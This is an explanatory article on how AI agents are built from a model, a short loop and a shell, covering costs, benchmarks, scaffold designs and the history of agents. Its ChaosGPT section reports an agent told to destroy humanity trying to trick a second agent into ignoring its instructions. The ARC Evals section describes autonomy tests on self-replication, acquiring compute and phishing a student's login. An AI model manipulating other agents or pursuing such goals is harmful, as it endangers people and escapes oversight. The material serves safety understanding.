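# Building AI agents from language models and a terminal: how easy it is and what that means for safety

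## What turns a language model into an agent?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that repeatedly carries out the actions the model chooses and shows it the results. A chatbot can explain how to repair software, but an agent can open the files, change them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Earendil, the company behind the agent program Pi, writes in its beginner's introduction *What is a Harness?* (2026) that coding was the first use of such agents and that the same design now underlies AI agents of every type.

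The program around the model can be under a hundred lines of code. A person with access to a capable model therefore needs hardly any programming to let it act on its own, which makes the subject part of AI safety as well as software engineering.

### Text in, text out

A language model is a large mathematical function, fitted to huge amounts of text, that takes in text and produces a continuation. It works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step the model gives a probability for every possible next token, the software running it picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. The input text is called the prompt. In most products the prompt begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the product's developer writes and the user usually doesn't see.

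A model on its own has "no memory between calls, and no loop", according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A chat service seems to remember a conversation because it sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. The Japanese software firm Classmethod points out that the customer pays for the entire history as input on every turn, so long conversations become slow and expensive. They can also outgrow the context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at one time. When the window is full, something outside the model has to shorten the history.

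A model's output is only text, even when it looks like an instruction to a computer. If a model writes `rm -r photos`, a command that deletes a folder called "photos", the folder disappears only if a person or program passes that line to a shell.

The shell is the program behind a terminal window that runs typed commands; the most common one is bash. It runs a command the same way whether a person typed it or a model generated it. Commands run with the permissions of the user who started the shell, so they can read, change and delete that user's files, start any installed program, and send and receive data over the internet. They can also read any passwords and access keys the user has left in files or in the session's settings, where keys are often stored. For instance, the standard Python library for Anthropic's models looks for the customer's key in an environment variable, as the course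 provider Educative explains, and programs started from a shell normally inherit such variables.

### The tool call and the loop

A tool call connects the model's text to the shell. It is a request, in a fixed format, for the surrounding program to run a particular function or command. The developer gives the model a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model can then include a tool's name and inputs in its reply. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the tool.

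The guide sets out the cycle in five steps, which together make up the agent loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, and the reply carries a marker showing that it stopped for that reason.
3. The program runs each call and records the output.
4. The program sends everything back: the original messages, the model's reply and the new output.
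5. The program repeats from step 2 until a reply arrives with a different marker, for example because the model has given a final answer, has refused, or has hit a length limit.

Suppose a user asks why a script crashes. In its first reply, the model calls the shell tool to run the script. The program runs the command and returns the error message, which names a missing file. The model's second call lists the folder, and the listing shows the file under a slightly different name. A third call corrects the name in the script, a fourth runs the script again, and the fifth reply is an ordinary sentence telling the user what was wrong. Nobody wrote these steps in advance. The model chose each later command based on the output of the one before, and the program only ran the commands and passed the text along.

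Two details complicate this division of labour. Anthropic publishes fixed tool formats for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them, so Claude handles those formats more reliably than home-made equivalents. Some of an agent's skill with a terminal therefore comes from the model's training, whoever writes the program. Anthropic also runs a loop on its own machines for web search and some code execution before the customer receives any reply, so in those cases it operates part of the agent itself.

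### Agent = model + scaffold

The scaffold is all the code around the model that makes it an agent. Many engineers now call it the harness, and the usual formula is "Agent = Model + Harness". In *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) trace the formula's popularity to a series of articles that an engineer named Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026.

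"Scaffold" and "harness" are close to synonyms, and writers who distinguish them disagree about how. Barbaste and colleagues use "scaffold" for the structural code, including the loop, and "harness" for the finished product built on it, including the user interface and permission system. Hugging Face counts the loop as part of the harness and uses "scaffolding" for the model's instructions, its tool descriptions and the rules for what it remembers. Using "scaffold" broadly, to mean everything except the model, avoids this disagreement.

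A framework, by contrast, is a library, such as LangChain or AutoGen, that a developer imports to build an agent. A framework is optional, and none of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined uses a general-purpose one to run its agent. The term "evaluation harness" adds to the confusion because it refers to software that wraps a whole agent to run it against test tasks.

Scaffolds in the same study range from roughly 100 lines of code, in mini-SWE-agent, to about 1.1 million. The study divides a scaffold into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the handling of memory, the permission rules, the coordination of several agents, and the means for users to add features. Mini-SWE-agent has all but one of these. Most of the extra code in the large products is for things like safety, convenience and extensions rather than for getting the task done.

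### The four things an agent needs

To run an agent, a person needs a model, a scaffold, a computer to run the commands on, and credentials for whatever the agent will access.

Someone building an agent can get the model in one of two ways. The first is to pay for a service in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and the customer sends text to it over the internet. The developer can inspect requests, refuse some of them, and close the account. The second is to use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone who has or can rent powerful enough hardware can run the model, and nobody can withdraw it after it is published.

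Getting a scaffold only requires writing or downloading some code. Earendil describes a translation layer, present in most scaffolds, that lets the same program work with models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or with open-weight models. The company presents this as giving users more freedom, which it does, but it also lets a user whom one provider turns away keep the scaffold and switch to another model.

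The computer can be the user's own laptop, a rented server, or a sandbox, which is an isolated environment meant to confine the effects of the commands. It is usually a different machine from the one that runs the model. A model in a distant data centre can delete files on a user's laptop because the scaffold on the laptop executes the model's commands.

Credentials are passwords, access keys and logged-in sessions. An agent on an empty rented server can calculate, write programs and read public web pages. It needs a mailbox login to read someone's mail and a payment account to spend money. The owner may give it credentials deliberately, but an agent with a shell may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it, such as an access key stored in an environment variable.

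Which of the four is scarce matters a great deal for safety, because a control on something easily available elsewhere will stop very few people.

### Two measures of what agents can do

Much of the evidence about agents comes in the form of two measures, and both are easy to misread.

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real software bugs. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used problem reports that programmers on 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. The scoring software then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before the repair and is run again to check that the agent's changes broke nothing else. The agent gets credit for a bug only if both sets pass.

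Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, three to each problem, and threw out 68.3%, mostly because the report was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The 500 problems in the Verified set came from the remainder. Most are small jobs. The screeners judged that 196 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

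The test has since become less useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. They found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models from three developers could reproduce some of the original human repairs from memory, so those problems had been in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and the research institute Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A difference of a few points between two recent models therefore means little, but a rise from a third of the problems to three quarters is still informative, as is a comparison of two scaffolds around the same model.

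The second measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task of about eight hours is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

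The method starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Agents then try each task several times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

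Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the time a person takes to do the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to the agent's record. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the curve predicts success on 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes and about 23% of tasks that take eight hours. This agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, which is typical of what Kwa and colleagues found.

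The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon is also more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

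The human times are also a rough yardstick. METR's testers start each task without knowing the background, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged 2026 suite had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changes the speed at which horizons double by less than 10%, but that a systematic error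 in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend therefore deserves more trust than any single figure, especially at the top of the range. METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its November update added much longer tasks.

Both measures test a model running inside a scaffold, so a carelessly built scaffold would make the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is with a better one. Before measuring, METR's staff try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They try different scaffolds and fix avoidable failures on a separate set of practice tasks.

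That matters because many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what their models can do. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could carry out a given dangerous task or at which the policy requires stronger protection. The developer tests the model and applies the policy. Somebody else may then add a scaffold that turns the model into an agent, at almost no cost and without asking anyone, which raises the question of what limits the danger.

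## How little code does an agent with a terminal need?

An agent that can use a terminal needs about 60 lines of Python. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, contains a complete program of that length. Their group, at Princeton and Stanford, created SWE-bench and also built mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent with the same design as this program. Mini-SWE-agent has fixed more than 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

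The program consists of three short functions and a loop. One function sends the messages to the model and returns the reply, another finds the command in the reply, and the third runs the command. Apart from Python itself, the program needs only a library for contacting the model. Other languages work just as well. For example, Nader writes the same kind of loop as a shell script in *You Could've Invented Claude Code*.

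### The loop line by line

The pseudocode below follows the tutorial's plan and adds the limits and stop phrase that mini-SWE-agent uses. The figures of 50 steps and $5 are examples.

```
 1  messages = [standing instructions, the user's task]
 2  steps = 0, spent = 0
 3  loop:
 4      if steps >= 50 or spent >= $5: quit
 5      reply = ask_model(messages)
 6      steps = steps + 1, spent = spent + price of this reply
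 7      add reply to messages
 8      command = find_command(reply)
 9      if there is no single command: add a format reminder, go to 3
10      output = run_in_new_shell(command, time limit 30 seconds)
11      if output starts with the stop phrase: quit
12      add output to messages
```

Line 1 creates the message list, which is the agent's only memory apart from the files on the computer. The standing instructions, three short sentences in the tutorial, tell the model how to mark a command and how to finish.

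Line 4 stops a run that has gone on too long or cost too much. The tutorial's program has no such line, so it continues until the model ends the run, an error crashes it or the user kills it. Mini-SWE-agent checks its limits before each query, so a run can exceed the spending limit by the cost of one step.

Lines 5 to 7 send the whole list to the model and add its reply to the end. Mini-SWE-agent never edits or shortens the list, so a developer who reads the log of a run sees exactly the text that the model received (*Nano SWE Agent*, mini-SWE-agent's project page).

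The model writes its command in ordinary text between agreed markers, and line 8 extracts it with a pattern search, so the loop also works with models that have no tool-call feature. Weaker models sometimes get the markers wrong, in which case line 9 sends a reminder with an example of the correct form.

Line 10 runs a string as a shell command, which takes a single call to Python's standard library. The tutorial's version of that call also gives the command the program's own environment variables, which may include the access key for the model.

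The time limit stops commands that would otherwise never finish. For example, if the model opens the text editor vim, it will wait indefinitely for keystrokes. The tutorial's basic program crashes when a command reaches the 30-second limit. An improved version catches the error and adds its text to the message list, so that the model can try something else. Lieret and colleagues recommend handling every foreseeable error this way, because one line replaces a great deal of special-purpose repair code.

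Line 11 ends the run. In mini-SWE-agent, the model finishes by printing a fixed phrase with the `echo` command. In the tutorial's simpler version, the run ends when the command is `exit`.

### A new shell for every command

Mini-SWE-agent starts a separate process for each command. Most earlier agents kept one shell open and typed each command into it, as a person would. Mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* lists three problems with that approach. Detecting when a command has finished is hard, and every method the developers tried was unreliable. A bad command can kill the shell that later commands depend on. Interrupting a command can also garble the output of later ones.

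If each command runs in a new shell, a change of folder or environment variable lasts only for that command. The model has to start each command by switching to the right folder, which some models do without instructions. Changes to files last because they are saved on disk.

This design also makes the agent easy to confine. A developer can use `docker exec` in the call that runs commands, so that they run inside a container, a common kind of sandbox. The rest of the loop stays the same.

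The group's earlier agent, SWE-agent, had special tools for viewing and editing files. Mini-SWE-agent has only bash, and its developers say that more capable models made most of those tools unnecessary. The scaffold does so little that SWE-bench uses it on a leaderboard meant to compare models rather than agents.

The often-quoted 100 lines cover only the core of mini-SWE-agent. Barbaste and colleagues put the whole source tree at about 5,000 lines, which includes code for contacting different models, running commands in different environments and starting a run. Someone using one model on one computer needs hardly any of that extra code, so the tutorial's 60 lines are a better guide to how much one person has to write.

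A person who can't program can have a current model write such a loop. Anthropic describes its Claude Fable 5.2 model as able to take on large, loosely defined problems across several code repositories and to test its own work. A 60-line program with a public tutorial is trivial by comparison. Software can also improve an existing scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that starts with a bash-only loop and automatically revises its tools, memory and other parts, based on records of the agent's performance.

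### One task in four turns

In *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, Gulati reproduces the message list from a small run, which shows what the model receives at each turn. The user asks the agent to test the Collatz conjecture and to find the starting number, up to one million, that gives the longest Collatz sequence. A Collatz sequence starts with any positive whole number. The next number is half the current one if that is even, or three times the current one plus one if it is odd. The conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1.

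On the first turn, the model receives two messages. One contains the standing instructions, which require it to explain its reasoning and then give exactly one command. The other contains the task, a suggested procedure, sample commands, the stop phrase and the name of the operating system. The model replies that it wants to look for existing code and gives the command `ls -la`, which lists the files in the folder.

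At the second turn, the model receives four messages: the original two, its own reply, and the list of files with a code showing that the command succeeded. It then searches those files for the word "collatz". Neither command helps much with a mathematical puzzle, but both follow the suggested procedure, which is meant for repairing software and starts with finding and reading the relevant files.

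At the third turn the list has six messages, and the newest shows that the search found nothing. The model writes a short Python program that computes every sequence up to the limit. A single command saves the program as a file and runs it.

On the fourth turn, the model receives eight messages, the last of which is the program's output. Every starting number up to one million reached 1, and the longest sequence, with 525 numbers, began at 837,799. The calculation took 1.12 seconds. The model then prints the stop phrase, which ends the loop.

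The answer is correct, but nothing in the loop checked it. The scaffold stopped because it found the phrase, and it would have done the same if the answer were wrong. It also treated listing a folder the same way as the third command, which put a new program on the user's computer and started it.

### What fifty steps cost

The model rereads the whole message list at every step, so the cost grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose that the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $a$ tokens, counting both the model's reply and the output of the command. Over $N$ steps the model reads

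$$NP + a\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more at each step, 50 steps come to 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000 tokens. The finished conversation is only 52,000 tokens long, so the model has read about 25 times as much text as the conversation contains. Because of the squared term, a run of 100 steps needs 5.15 million input tokens, nearly four times as many.

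Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the input for 50 steps costs $10.60. If the model wrote half of the added text and the commands produced the rest, its 25,000 output tokens would add $1.00, for a total of $11.60.

Caching cuts this sharply. A provider can store the calculations it made for a piece of text and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that coding agents avoid changing earlier messages for this reason. A list that only grows at the end, like mini-SWE-agent's, suits caching well.

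For this model, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, which is 1.25 times the normal input price, and $0.20 per million to read it back. Over the 50 steps, the program stores 51,000 tokens for $0.51 and reads back the other 1,274,000 input tokens for $0.25. This cuts the input cost from $10.60 to $0.76 and brings the cost of the whole run to $1.76, most of which now pays for the text the model writes.

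If a command takes longer than five minutes, the stored text can expire, which reduces the saving because storing it again costs money. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, which would raise the input cost of this run to $1.07.

A real run may use far more tokens per step, especially if the model reads long files or reasons at length before each command. Still, fifty turns at a terminal with one of the strongest public models may cost less than two dollars, so price is hardly a barrier to a single run.

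### What the larger scaffolds add

If 60 lines are enough, why does OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, have about 1.1 million? Barbaste and colleagues' study of eleven scaffolds gives the most detailed answer. They read the source code of the July 2026 versions of coding agents from four model developers (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe) and of seven open-source projects: mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Aider, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. For Claude Code, they had to rely on a copy of the source that had circulated publicly since March, so their account of it may be out of date.

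For each of the seven parts of a scaffold, they identified the smallest and largest versions in use:

| Part | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Mini-SWE-agent: one plain loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with actions run in parallel |
| Connection to the model | Mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one prompt template | Hermes: five connection methods and settings for 29 providers |
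| Tools | Mini-SWE-agent: bash | Claude Code: 43 tools, many loaded only when needed |
| Memory | Mini-SWE-agent: a message list that keeps growing | Codex: a background agent that turns past sessions into lasting notes |
| Permissions | Mini-SWE-agent: limits on steps and cost | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews commands, and a sandbox |
| Several agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start further agents |
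| Added features | Mini-SWE-agent: replaceable Python parts | Pi: almost everything is an extension |

In OpenCode, about three fifths of the source, not counting tests, consists of user interfaces and other ways to connect to the program.

The larger scaffolds also recover better from problems. Gemini CLI stops the agent after five identical tool calls in a row, and OpenCode records the state of the project's files at each step so the user can undo changes. Seven of the eleven have a model summarise older messages when the context window starts to fill up. Mini-SWE-agent lets its message list grow. At 1,000 new tokens per step, the list would take almost a thousand steps to fill a million-token window, but an agent that reads large files would fill it much sooner.

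Whether an agent controls costs has little to do with how much code it has. Mini-SWE-agent has a spending limit, and Mistral's Vibe has one for each session. Pi has no spending limit or step limit. Its creator, Zechner, writes in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) that he never found a use for a step limit.

### No special library required

Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven systems runs its agent with a general-purpose framework. They checked each project's list of outside libraries and searched about four million lines of code for LangChain, AutoGen and about a dozen others. They had expected to find at least one and spent several weeks looking for exceptions. Google's agent doesn't use either of Google's frameworks. The closest case is OpenCode, which uses an outside library to communicate with models but has its own loop. The search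 could have missed a framework that a program loads only while running.

The likely reason is that a framework can hide the exact prompts and replies, which makes faults harder to trace, and the loop it replaces is short anyway. The loop needs a list, a text search and a way to start other programs. Every common programming language has those, so safety measures cannot rely on controlling the supply of a specialised component.

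Barbaste and colleagues also offer their own scaffold of about 90 lines. Its four tools run shell commands, read a file, write a file and replace a passage of text. It has the same limits of 50 turns and $5 as the pseudocode above, stops any command after two minutes, and summarises the conversation once that exceeds roughly 120,000 tokens. They leave the reader to write the code that contacts the model. They conjecture that the scaffold would match mini-SWE-agent's results with a leading model, but they did not test this.

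### No check on what runs

The most important thing a minimal loop lacks is a check between lines 8 and 10 of the pseudocode. The shell runs whatever command the model writes, even one that deletes the wrong folder. Mini-SWE-agent has a mode where the user confirms each command, but the user has to turn it on. Barbaste and colleagues call the agent's limits on steps and cost "sufficient for benchmark evaluation but inadequate for production use".

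Codex puts several checks in that gap. It first compares a command with written rules that allow it, forbid it or send it for approval. A separate model session can review commands that need approval, and Codex refuses a command if the review times out or produces a garbled verdict. The operating system then limits which files the command can change and whether it can reach the network. As a simpler precaution, Hermes blocks twelve kinds of command, such as erasing the whole disk, even when the user has switched off all other approvals.

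A large scaffold doesn't necessarily have strong confinement, though. Five of the eleven systems have no built-in sandbox, including OpenCode, which has about 578,000 lines of code. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system, can run its commands in a container, and a user who sets this up may be better protected than someone who runs a much larger system unconfined.

Pi has four tools, and its instructions and tool descriptions together take up fewer than 1,000 tokens. It deliberately runs every command with the user's full permissions and never asks for approval. Zechner calls the protections in other coding agents "mostly security theater". He argues that an agent that can read private data, run code and use the network can always find some way to leak the data. Cutting off the network would prevent this but make the agent mostly useless, and a list of approved websites can be worked around.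 He adds that most people switch the approvals off anyway to get their work done.

This is a good argument against relying on approval prompts to stop an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a file that the agent will read. It is a much weaker argument against checks in general, because many harmful commands are mistakes rather than attempts to get around a rule. A sandbox that makes other folders read-only will prevent accidental deletions in them, even if it can't stop someone determined to steal data. Zechner himself suggests that people who are uncomfortable with full access run Pi in a container.

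The large scaffolds also lack an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Barbaste and colleagues read the standing instructions in all eleven systems and found none. Someone who replaces a commercial coding agent with a 60-line loop therefore loses its command checks and sandbox, but no instruction against misuse. With either scaffold, a refusal has to come from the model's training or from the company that provides access to the model.

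## Why did such loops fail in 2023 and work two years later?

The agent loop is older than the models that use it well. Researchers described it in October 2022, and in the spring of 2023 a program built around it topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Agents then rarely finished anything harder than a simple search. Around the end of 2025, mini-SWE-agent was fixing about three quarters of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with much the same loop. Its scaffold was simpler than many earlier ones, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

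### Thoughts, actions and observations

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form. The model writes a thought, which is a sentence or two of reasoning, and then an action. The result of the action is called an observation. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the prompt, so the model can use it in later steps to follow a plan or keep track of progress.

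"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its parameters. The prompt contained between one and six worked examples to show the model the format. In ALFWorld, a text game, the model did chores in a simulated house by typing commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". It completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts and 57% on average across the six. Without written thoughts between commands, the best prompt reached 45%. In a simulated online shop, the agent bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, while human experts managed about 60%.

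These were small worlds with few possible actions, and even there the agents often got stuck. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the loop answered 27.4% correctly, slightly fewer than the same model got by reasoning without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of the loop's wrong answers by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. Often the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

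*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt on the ALFWorld result as well. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes the success to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. It also reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affect performance. If that is right, the models were largely imitating a worked solution and had little ability to handle tasks that differed from the example.

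### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a role and up to five goals. The program had the model split the goals into smaller tasks, and let it search the web, save files and start further agents. Users soon found that Auto-GPT invented facts and kept attempting the same subtask. Each attempt cost money, because OpenAI charged about $30 per million tokens the model read and $60 per million it wrote.

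About a week after the release, one user told a modified copy, named ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The user also switched on "continuous" mode, in which the program runs until it has met its goals. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the agent searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers who liked such weapons. It also started a second agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching by itself. Its only outside effect was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

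The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was already available, so the stunt is weak evidence about the best models of the day. It does show that the other parts of an agent achieve little without a capable model. The user supplied a malicious goal, an unattended loop and internet access, but the model couldn't turn them into a workable plan.

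### Four agents and twelve tasks

ARC Evals, the organisation now called METR, ran a more careful test. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how close agents were to surviving on their own, which meant earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves on new machines, and switching strategies when one failed.

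They built four agents from GPT-4, a pre-release version of GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest agent, GPT-4 with only bash, was similar to the 60-line program in the last section. The other three could also browse the web and delegate work to fresh copies of the model.

Each agent tried 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's university login with a phishing email. The student was real and had agreed to take part, and staff were to intercept the emails and act as the student. When a model refused a step, staff replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go ahead, since they were measuring ability rather than willingness.

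The four agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, and the best agent finished four of the twelve tasks. All four found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks.

In the logs, agents could often carry out single steps but could not recover from setbacks. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the student, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a web host's sign-up form. Another agent, which had to make its own scaffold restart after a crash, tested its script with a command that would have killed the scaffold if the two had been on the same machine. One of the four agents ended up in a repetitive loop in more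 than half of its unfinished tasks.

Limited memory was part of the problem. The pre-release GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. The earlier cost example assumed 2,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 more per step, which would fill that window in six steps. The released GPT-4 had a 32,000-token window, enough for 30 steps. When the window overflowed, the simplest scaffold dropped the oldest actions, so the model could lose the record of what it had already tried. But Claude had a 100,000-token window and still failed most of the same tasks, so memory can't have been the only problem.

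Kinniment and colleagues warned against taking much comfort from the results. They expected that further training of the same models, even for some other purpose, could produce "substantially more competent agents". They also thought their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

### Special tools, then only bash

One response to these failures was to improve the scaffold. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that a bare terminal suits language models badly, much as programmers prefer a good editor to a plain command line. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it often prints nothing after a change, so the model can't tell whether the change was correct. A careless search can also fill the prompt with irrelevant text.

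SWE-agent had tools made for a language model. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time. An editing command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result, and rejected changes that introduced syntax errors. Searches returned at most 50 results, and the scaffold shortened every output except the latest five to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent fixed 18% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original test, compared with 11% for an agent that had only a shell. When Yang and colleagues swapped in a search tool that showed matches one by one, SWE-agent's score fell to 12%, below the 15.7% it got with no search tool. The model tended to look at every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

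In 2025 the same group dropped the special tools and released mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench leaderboard describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". The scores support the group's view that stronger models can do without most of those tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, lists a score of 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified for SWE-agent, which used purpose-built tools and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Mini-SWE-agent, with a plain shell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 52.8%.

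A version of SWE-agent with shell and editing tools scored 63.2% with the same Claude model, so the tools still had some value. But the newer models weakened the claim that an agent needs such tools to be useful.

### One scaffold, successive models

Mini-SWE-agent stayed nearly the same while the models changed, so its scores are the best available record of what the models contributed. The table shows its results on SWE-bench Verified with successive Claude models. The first five figures come from Guo and colleagues, and the last comes from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, as of September 2026.

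| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

Other developers' models improved too. GPT-5.5 reached 82.6%, and by September 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had both passed 96%.

The runs did not all use the same settings. Opus 4.5, for instance, scored 76.8% with extended reasoning and 74.4% with a medium amount, but that difference is small next to the 24-point rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last row needs more caution because OpenAI's audit found material flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones, and memory of the published repairs may have helped it.

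Costs also fell. In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo spent an average of $1.67 on each bug it fixed in SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench (2025) put the cost of a full run of mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini at $18, or less than four cents per bug. GPT-5-mini scored about five points lower than GPT-5. Opus 5 cost $1.29 per bug and took just under ten minutes.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test, shows the same trend. The agent gets a task and a sandbox with a command line, and a script checks whether it has left the sandbox in the right state. The tasks often involve installing software, reading logs and deciding when the job is finished. Guo and colleagues report that one scaffold, Terminus 2, scored 35.2% with GPT-5, 54.0% with GPT-5.2 and 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Codex program went from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5, although the program may also have changed between those runs.

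### How small errors add up

A modest improvement in a model can make a large difference to an agent because a long task offers many chances to go wrong. Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success $S$, and the number of steps $n_{1/2}$ at which it falls to one half, are

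$$S = p^{\,n}, \qquad n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Someone who watched the two agents for only a few steps would hardly notice a difference.

Repairing mistakes works as well as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step, and notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, then only a fraction $e(1-r)$ of its steps do lasting damage. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.9$, that fraction is 0.001, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nothing. Repairs take extra steps, but they add little when the agent makes only one mistake per hundred steps. The agents of 2023 were especially bad at noticing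 and repairing mistakes, since they often responded to an error message by running the same command again.

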